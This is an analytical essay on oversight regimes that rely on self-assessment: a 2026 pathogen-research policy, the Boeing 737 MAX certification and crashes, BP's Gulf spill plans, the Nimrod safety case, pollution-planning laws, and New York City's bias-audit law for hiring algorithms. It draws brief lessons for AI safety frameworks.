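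Scientists now make the first decision, in writing, about whether the policy covers their work. Their institutions certify that decision, and the funding agency checks it. Each year, the independent body may also audit up to 25 percent of the cases in which a scientist has said that the policy does not apply, though the policy does not require it to audit that many. Such audits could supply the evidence missing under the 2017 framework. If scientists submitted 10,000 such statements in a year and ten were wrong, a random audit of 300 would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, while an audit of 2,500 would have about a 94 percent chance.

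A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Because the penalty is so large and the policy's boundary is unclear, a cautious laboratory may drop useful work that the policy was not meant to stop. In the article carried by 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, warned that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. By early December 2026, ASPR had posted no reviews under the policy and was still promising details of the independent body, though the deadline for setting it up had passed in October.

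The policy also leaves open most of the gap in oversight of privately funded research, ten years after the advisory board first asked the government to close it. Universities and companies that receive federal money for life sciences must report risky research they fund from other sources. Those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take a further act of Congress.

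## The Boeing 737 MAX: a manufacturer assessing its own design

Under the 2026 pathogen policy, scientists first decide whether the rules cover their work, and somebody outside the laboratory then checks the decision. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must check and certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service, but the law lets it delegate much of that work to the manufacturer's own employees. In March 2017 the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design with larger engines. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

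These rules required much more of Boeing than filing a document and carrying on as before. The MAX spent about five years in certification, and the FAA divided the work into 91 plans. But Boeing employees often decided whether Boeing had met a requirement, and the FAA depended on Boeing for the information it would have needed to disagree.

### Why the FAA delegates

The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years because a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than outsiders do, aircraft have become more complex, and the FAA has few specialists. Its office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to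 act for the FAA. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer, known as designees, and deal with them directly. Under a programme created in 2005 and fully in place by 2009, it authorises the company, which appoints and manages the designees itself. At Boeing, designees communicated with the FAA's specialists through managers. This saved the FAA from answering many separate inquiries but made it harder for a worried designee to reach anyone at the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees once knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

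The FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and to review new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of its 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, nearly nine tenths.

### How MCAS changed and its safety assessment did not

The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled near a stall, which happens when the nose is too high for the wings to keep producing enough lift. FAA rules require smooth handling in these conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them on any flight.

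In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely perform. In its hazard assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, which depended on how the pilots responded. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds, and Boeing did not rate the fault as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

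That rating determined how reliable the system had to be. Under FAA guidance, a failure with "major" effects should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. A sensor that gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours is good enough for a system whose failure would be major, but it fails 10,000 times too often for one whose failure would be catastrophic. If MCAS needed two such independent sensors to agree, both would be wrong in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

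Boeing had evidence that the four-second assumption was unsafe. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about the result. Boeing said no rule had required it to share the documents.

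In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near stalls at lower speeds. Boeing's managers approved a new version of MCAS that could activate at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. It could also activate repeatedly, so two activations that the pilots failed to reverse could move the stabilizer about eight times as far as one activation of the original version.

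After this change, Boeing did not reassess MCAS or analyse what a single failure, or several together, would now do. An international panel of regulators, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider use of MCAS at low speed. The paperwork therefore described a weaker system than the one on the aircraft. (An AI developer runs a similar risk if it relies on an earlier model's evaluation when it releases a new one.)

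The FAA could have caught the problem with MCAS. In April 2015 it retained approval of one of the main safety analyses covering the system, but in December 2016 it accepted a revised version and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected a second analysis because some information needed correcting, but it let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

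### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX triggered MCAS during a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings he had seen but did not mention cutting the power. Another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

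Maintenance also played a part in the first crash. A Florida workshop had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked the workshop's certificate. But because of the aircraft's design, one bad sensor was enough to leave the pilots struggling for control. In the FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the repaired MAX, the first three safety issues were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how much control it had over the tail. Boeing employees had asked about the first two before certification.

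### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed. The dispute is over how Boeing described the system and which FAA staff knew about the redesign.

In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature that also moved the stabilizer. A designee, whose job was to represent the FAA, approved the plan. The description was technically accurate, as the House Transportation Committee concedes, and some of the material Boeing gave the FAA did call MCAS new. But the FAA gave MCAS little attention. None of the 88 papers it wrote on particular certification issues for the MAX was specifically about MCAS.

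According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS. FAA flight-test staff knew that the changes gave MCAS more control over the tail, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the redesign and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts could be true, because communication between FAA offices was poor.

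The omission mattered most for pilot training. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who made the request knew about the redesign. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

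### Delegation, missing information and commercial pressure

Boeing's designees noticed some of the important problems with MCAS, although critics often blame delegation for the crashes. In December 2015, one designee asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause MCAS to malfunction. After a test flight in June 2016, another questioned its repeated activation. Colleagues explained the concerns away, in one case by wrongly saying that MCAS would shut down if the sensor failed. The designees did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

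The FAA's own work was not always better. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the worst effects of such a fire and that the FAA's review had missed the omission. On the MAX, FAA managers overruled their own specialists about the protection of rudder cables. Taking certification back from Boeing would not have fixed either problem.

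Missing information explains more of what happened with MCAS than delegation does. Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, it would have struggled to assess the system from documents that described an earlier version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on it and found that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it fits the evidence. Delegation made the problem worse because the FAA gave up its review of the safety analyses just when one of its engineers might have asked whether they were current.

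Commercial pressure helps explain why so few people at Boeing wanted to reopen the question. The company was racing to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 on order and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. By comparison, Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 to settle 13 unrelated FAA investigations, and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement.

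Boeing's employees seem to have believed that MCAS was safe, so the crashes can't be explained simply as a cost of business that the company accepted. The 20-month grounding that followed cost Boeing billions of dollars, far more than the discount to Southwest. When an engineer asked in 2016 whether the system's repeated activations were a safety issue, a colleague thought not, except that a pilot might fight the system and end up with the tail badly out of position, which is what happened in both crashes. A large financial incentive can make people slow to test a convenient assumption even when they would not knowingly accept a disaster.

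Official findings on compliance suggest that stricter enforcement would not have been enough. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, even though the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS.

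Politicians drew different lessons from this. House Republicans called the Democratic report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, two of their leaders said that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions needed another look. But a Senate Commerce Committee investigation under a Republican chairman also criticized the FAA and Boeing, finding that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the FAA was recertifying the MAX.

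### The safety record as a defence of delegation

The best argument for delegation is that flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on delegation. In August 2018 the agency reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in U.S. commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, U.S. airlines flew more than 90 million flights, and one passenger was killed. Flying could hardly have become so safe if the people designing and certifying aircraft had generally been careless.

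Still, the record is a poor test of the programme Boeing used. It reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control as well as aircraft design, and most of the airliners in service during those years had been certified before the programme was fully in place. It also covers only American airlines, so it includes neither MAX crash. The House Transportation Committee names two Boeing models developed under the programme, the 787 and the MAX, and regulators grounded both. Two models are too few to justify condemning delegation, particularly as the committee did not study other manufacturers. The long record supports delegating routine work to people who know the aircraft much more strongly than it supports letting a company approve a new system that can push the nose down without a pilot's command.

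### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. *ACSAA Section By Section*, from Senator Cantwell's office, shows that the act also bars the FAA from delegating work on features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. With MCAS, the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* describes this conditional limit as a ban on delegating novel features of critical components.

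Designees now need the FAA's approval as well as the company's, and the FAA can remove them. The Act also ordered an expert panel to review manufacturers' delegated authority. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against designees, because managers could still affect designees' pay and risk of being laid off.

A month earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Accident investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The accident shows that the reform had not made Boeing's work reliable or the FAA's supervision adequate, but it does not show that the new limits on delegation failed, because this was a production failure and the Act deals mainly with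 design. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, reports that a later inspector general's audit found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems on the 737 and 787.

A better test of the Act would be whether the FAA now receives and questions a revised safety analysis when a manufacturer changes a system late in development, but there is little public evidence on this. The rules for updated versions of old aircraft focus on the parts that have changed, although a small change can affect the whole aircraft and its crew. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended that the FAA revise these rules to deal with new technology in existing models. The FAA agreed, but the inspector general still lists the recommendation as open.

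## Oil spill plans and safety cases: documents as proof of readiness

The FAA certified the 737 MAX partly based on documents that described an earlier version of MCAS. In offshore drilling, the American government relied on companies' plans for possible spills. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required companies that ship, store or drill for oil to plan for the worst spill they could cause. Offshore operators sent their plans to the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior. Under the rules in the MMS's *Oil Spill Response Plans*, each operator had to describe in detail what it would do in a spill, and the agency had to approve the plan.

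Lawmakers often require firms to plan when they don't know which equipment or limit to prescribe. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, call this a management-based approach because it acts on how a firm runs itself. One of their examples is Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme. Plant managers must assess what could go wrong, write an emergency plan and set up training, but the programme doesn't specify what technology to install or how safe the plant has to be.

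Writing a plan can reduce danger in two ways, both of which require someone to look for problems. The writer may notice a problem and fix it, or a reader may notice one and object.

### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and over the next 87 days more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The federal Minerals Management Service (MMS) had approved BP's response plan for the Gulf.

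BP's spill plan said it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day, several times what came out of the Macondo well. It also said BP's contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day, almost ten times the highest estimate of the flow, according to IADC's *BP's Role*, a drilling trade association's archived summary of the official findings. The contractors were soon overwhelmed. Planners had expected skimmers, which lift oil off the water, to do most of the recovery, but the US Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report* estimates that they recovered 3 or 4 percent of the oil released.

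BP had planned much less for stopping the leak. If nobody could shut off the source, BP would "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation". Its only tested method for stopping a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes months.

The other big companies were no better prepared. Henry Waxman, the Democrat who chaired the House energy committee, asked five oil companies for their plans and described the results in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010). The ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips plans contained the same passage about technical experts as BP's. One contractor had written all five plans, each at least 500 pages long, and itself called them "cookie cutter" plans. Four of them discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. The plans also gave emergency contact details for experts who had died long before,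 according to *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans* (2010), from Senator Ed Markey's office.

The mentions of walruses were harmless in themselves, but they suggest that neither the companies nor the agency had read the plans closely.

Oil Watchdog's *Final Thoughts* (2010) reported that ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the hearing the similarities should not be much of a surprise. He had a point, because companies that hire the same cleanup firms will describe the same boats, and five separate fleets would be wasteful. But the shared stock was small for a disaster. All five companies relied on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil, at one site in Mississippi. Responders to BP's spill used 1.84 million gallons, more than 80 times as much.

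Tillerson also argued that ExxonMobil's care in running its wells would have prevented the blowout. That may be true, but a response plan is not evidence for or against it.

### Why the regulator approved it

MMS regulations listed what a plan had to contain, such as a worst-case scenario, the likely path of the oil and a strategy for responding. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the agency shared few if any of the Gulf plans with other agencies. MMS sent only a few to its own environmental office for detailed review. The public could not comment on a plan before approval or read it afterwards. A reviewer could confirm that a plan had every required section, but would have needed tests or outside experts to learn whether the boats could collect the oil. The commission recommended that the regulator verify that operators can carry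 out their plans, which implies that it had not been doing so.

Local committees led by the Coast Guard wrote the government's spill plans for each stretch of coast. The Gulf plans generally had no worst-case scenario for offshore exploratory drilling. The Coast Guard's reviewers thought the committees had relied too heavily on company plans for the equipment needed in a very large spill. The New Orleans committee was supposed to meet every year but met seven times in ten years, and its minutes had no mention of a schedule for testing the equipment in its plan.

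Even a careful reader might have passed BP's recovery figures, because the official measure of readiness was wrong. Planners took the maximum rate at which a skimmer could pump and counted 20 percent of it as the skimmer's recovery capacity. By this measure, the equipment at the Macondo spill exceeded what the plan required. But a skimmer can pump only the oil it meets. Take an invented skimmer that can pump 10,000 barrels a day and therefore counts as 2,000. It sweeps a strip 15 metres wide at one knot, or 1,852 metres an hour, for 12 hours a day. In a slick a tenth of a millimetre thick, it meets

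*15 × 1,852 × 12 × 0.0001 = 33 cubic metres,*

or about 210 barrels, a tenth of its official capacity. In a slick one millimetre thick it would meet 2,100 barrels, and the official figure would be about right.

The commission wrote that the response capacity in the industry's plans did not exist. The Coast Guard's finding points to a somewhat different failure, which is more worrying for anybody drafting a law. Much of the equipment existed and met the standard, but the standard did not measure how much oil the equipment would recover. Burning the oil at sea removed large amounts when conditions were right. On 18 June alone, crews burned about 2.5 million gallons (60,000 barrels), perhaps a third of what skimmers removed during the entire spill.

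The system the Act created had, however, dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, according to the US Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*. The Coast Guard helps to run that system, but its claim is plausible because small spills happen often enough that crews get practice and persistent failures would be hard to hide.

After the disaster, the government split up the MMS. One of its successors, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), visits storage sites and checks that the equipment in the plans is ready and performs as its manufacturer specified, according to BSEE's *Equipment Preparedness Verification*. These checks would catch a broken pump, but a working skimmer could pass them and still reach very little oil in a spill. The campaign group Oceana found a similar weakness in the exploration plans that companies file before drilling.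 In its *Offshore Drilling Safety Report* (2011), Oceana said that companies now had to estimate how much oil they could clean up, but complained that the regulator had no numerical standard for judging the estimates and still approved applications because they were complete.

### The Nimrod safety case

In a spill plan, a company describes what it would do after an accident, while in a safety case it has to argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence, so a reader can see where the argument is weak. For an aircraft, one smaller claim might be that leaking fuel cannot reach anything hot enough to ignite it, supported by drawings and inspections. A reader could refute that claim by finding a fuel coupling next to an exposed hot pipe. Researchers and some developers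 now propose safety cases for advanced AI.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft had this flaw. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto an exposed hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled that it was the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

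The Nimrod already had a safety case. The defence company BAE Systems had written it with a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had been the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two figures can't be added together because some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe.

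So BAE's staff had recorded the relevant fire hazard without properly assessing it. A reader who asked what "open" meant beside that hazard might have saved the aircraft. The Review regarded the safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

Each organisation let the work through for its own reasons. BAE had planned it poorly and rushed it, and at the 2004 handover meetings it gave the others the misleading impression that the task was finished. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the ministry had paid a contractor to produce a safety case and accepted what it received with little challenge. The ministry's project team was also working under financial pressure and cuts. QinetiQ signed off without reading BAE's reports, and neither it nor the ministry asked the questions that would have exposed the gaps. A belief that the Nimrod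 was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years contributed to all these failures, although the design flaws had been there for most of that time.

Haddon-Cave thought other military safety cases had similar faults. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he objected that people wrote them to reach the answer they wanted, that auditors checked how they were produced rather than whether they were right, and that nobody kept them up to date. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says he wanted shorter documents that an organisation writes for itself. BP's plan would not have met that standard either.

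This evidence is not enough to condemn safety cases. The British military had required them only since 2002, and other dangerous industries had used them for longer. The evidence is also skewed, because inquiries usually follow accidents. The public learns in detail about the safety case for an aircraft that caught fire, but seldom about one that led an engineer to move a pipe. A fairer test would compare firms that had to plan with firms that did not, whether or not they later had accidents.

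### Planning laws that cut pollution

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made that comparison for toxic pollution. Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing the pollution. The laws set no emission limit and prescribed no technology. Bennear tracked reported toxic releases from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared how they changed in states with and without planning laws.

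Releases fell everywhere, so Bennear tested whether they fell further in states that required plants to plan. In an invented example, average releases drop from 100 tonnes to 80 in states without a planning law and from 100 to 56 in states with one. Since 56 is 30 percent less than 80, the law's estimated effect is a 30 percent cut. Bennear's actual estimate was also about 30 percent. Plants that had to plan were more likely to report changing their processes to create less waste. After about six years, she could no longer detect the effect.

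A cut of that size is remarkable for a law that mainly required a document, and it is strong evidence against dismissing all planning duties as paperwork. But the 30 percent figure is uncertain. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that reported releases can rise or fall when regulators watch more closely, depending on whether the regulators can verify the numbers. And if a plant replaces a listed chemical with a harmful unlisted one, its reported releases overstate the improvement. Still, plants also reported changing their processes, which suggests that at least part of the fall was real.

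Planning most likely worked here because it uncovered savings. A factory that lets solvent evaporate loses something it paid for, and may also pay to dispose of the solvent it catches. Managers who were satisficing had no particular reason to look for this waste until the law made them, and some of what they found was worth fixing for the savings alone. Firms could choose between paperwork and real change, and planning showed managers that real change cost less than they had thought. This would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant finds its easy savings first.

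Measurement probably helped too. Large plants had to report their toxic releases to the federal government every year, and the figures were public. If a plan had achieved nothing, the manager and his neighbours would see that in the next report, and he could try something else when he revised the plan. Bennear's comparison covers the combined effect of the laws, so it doesn't show how much each of these features contributed.

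### What rare disasters lack

For a deepwater blowout, measured results are the hardest of these conditions to meet. Suppose 50 offshore installations operate for ten years. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, the chance that none has one in that decade is 61 percent. If better planning cuts the annual risk to one in 10,000, that chance rises to 95 percent. Installations with the better planning are ten times safer, yet in most cases both groups would have the same disaster-free record to show a regulator. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying reassured people in much the same way.

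Repeated planning loses much of its value without results to learn from. In its *Guidelines for Oil Spill Response Plans in the Pacific OCS Region* (2009), the Minerals Management Service's Pacific office asked operators for a new or revised plan every two years. But an operator that has had no serious spill learns little in those two years about whether its plan would work. It can still update the telephone numbers, though some companies in the Gulf had not done so.

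A company that keeps equipment ready to cap a blown-out well will probably never use it, so its accounts show the cost every year but not the benefit. The commission put the economic losses from Macondo in the tens of billions of dollars, and a company that took even a small chance of such a loss seriously would have spent a good deal to reduce it. But a planning law does not make managers take that risk seriously if they can comply by hiring the same contractor as everyone else.

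Exercises can supply some of the missing results. The Coast Guard's reviewers wanted responders to fully deploy their equipment to test their plans for protecting sensitive coasts. A realistic trial of skimmers on thin, scattered slicks could have exposed the fault in the recovery formula before 2010. Developers with published AI safety frameworks can also test a model many times before releasing it. But an exercise covers only the accident its designers thought of, and a company that designs its own exercise has reason to choose one it can pass.

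## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: audits that were seldom published

New York City requires outside audits of hiring software, which is one way to address the problem of companies setting their own tests. Local Law 144, which passed in late 2021 and took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, which are programs that score, rank or screen candidates for jobs and promotions. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

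The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and summarises its requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask to apply a different way, but the employer need not agree unless another law requires it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

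### How an employer could decide it was exempt

The statute covers software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Since no product seemed to replace human judgement in hiring altogether, whether the law covered a product depended almost entirely on the meaning of "substantially".

DCWP had to define it. The department proposed a rule in September 2022, revised it in December after a public hearing, and changed it again after a second hearing in January, according to CIO Dive. Under the final test, as described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

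Suppose two employers score applicants with the same program. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the interview 40 percent and the score and work sample 30 percent each, so it doesn't need one, although the program would give the same applicants the same scores. Outsiders can't see these weights, and many managers probably couldn't state them so exactly.

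For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues read the 46 public comments from the last round of rulemaking. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the criterion, and DCWP kept it. People who knew the drafting told the researchers that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. DCWP could hardly have deleted a phrase in the statute, but it could have interpreted the phrase more broadly. The technical part of the definition is also narrow, leaving out a formula whose weights a person has set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

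### An audit that no tool can fail

The main number in an audit report is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. In an invented example, a tool screens 400 men and 300 women and advances 200 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, so the impact ratio for women is

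*0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.*

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scores above the median. The report must give ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is grounds for closer scrutiny. The tool in the example would have had to advance 120 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can post its 0.70 and keep using the tool. DCWP invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but not about a low ratio. A rejected applicant would instead have to bring a case under other discrimination laws, which still apply.

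A good ratio doesn't show that a tool picks qualified applicants, since a program that picked at random would also score close to 1. The ratio can also miss unequal treatment at a single employer, because an employer can use an audit that pools data from several companies with the same software, as long as it contributes data of its own. If its applicants make up 2 percent of the pool, the tool could treat them very unequally with little effect on the published figure.

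### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both.

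The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no sign that a firm has complied but cannot tell whether the law applied to it. They therefore do not conclude that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use a hiring algorithm, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has not published or has posted where it is hard to find. Employers can also lawfully send notices by email, which the students would have missed because they did not apply for jobs.

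So the 18 reports don't establish a compliance rate. The rate would be 90 percent if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9 percent if 200 did. (Both figures assume that all 18 employers had to publish, and one posted its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.) The four referrals of pathogen research were hard to interpret for the same reason.

Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, but this helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample overrepresented firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place about four months after enforcement began. Other employers, or the same ones a year later, might have published more.

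The contents of the published reports are more suspicious than their small number. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool. This pattern is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that they were.

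Employers had a reason not to publish their audits. One continuing violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and only if somebody notices it. A ratio that suggested bias, posted on the company's website, could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer bring a much more expensive case. Obeying the law was therefore riskiest for employers with the most biased tools, and a careful lawyer might well have advised them not to publish.

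### What the auditors described

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the new system, mostly auditors and others who helped employers prepare. They had little trouble with the arithmetic but struggled to get the data. The law binds employers, because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction, but vendors often hold the data that auditors need. Some vendors resisted handing it over, and confidentiality agreements made it harder to obtain.

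The rules forbid auditors to guess a candidate's race or sex, but interviewees said that some inferred it from names when data were missing. One employer had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are. Another interviewee pointed out that the guidance hardly mentioned sampling, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Nobody licenses these auditors, and some employers had used another department of their own company as the auditor, on the theory that it counted as independent.

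Auditors would earn more under a broader law, so they have a financial interest in criticizing the current law's narrow scope. Their accounts of poor data are more convincing because those accounts make their own profession look bad.

### A city department that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DCWP had relied mainly on complaints, but applicants are badly placed to complain because they may not know that a program scored them or how much weight the employer gave the score.

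People who did complain could easily be misdirected. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The Comptroller's audit counted two real complaints in two years, according to a software vendor's post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have received little such evidence through a helpline that misdirected most callers.

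The Comptroller also checked DCWP's reviews of 32 companies, in which the department had identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies were already known to have published audits, so the comparison shows that DCWP missed potential breaches in documents anyone could read. It doesn't cover employers that had published no audits.

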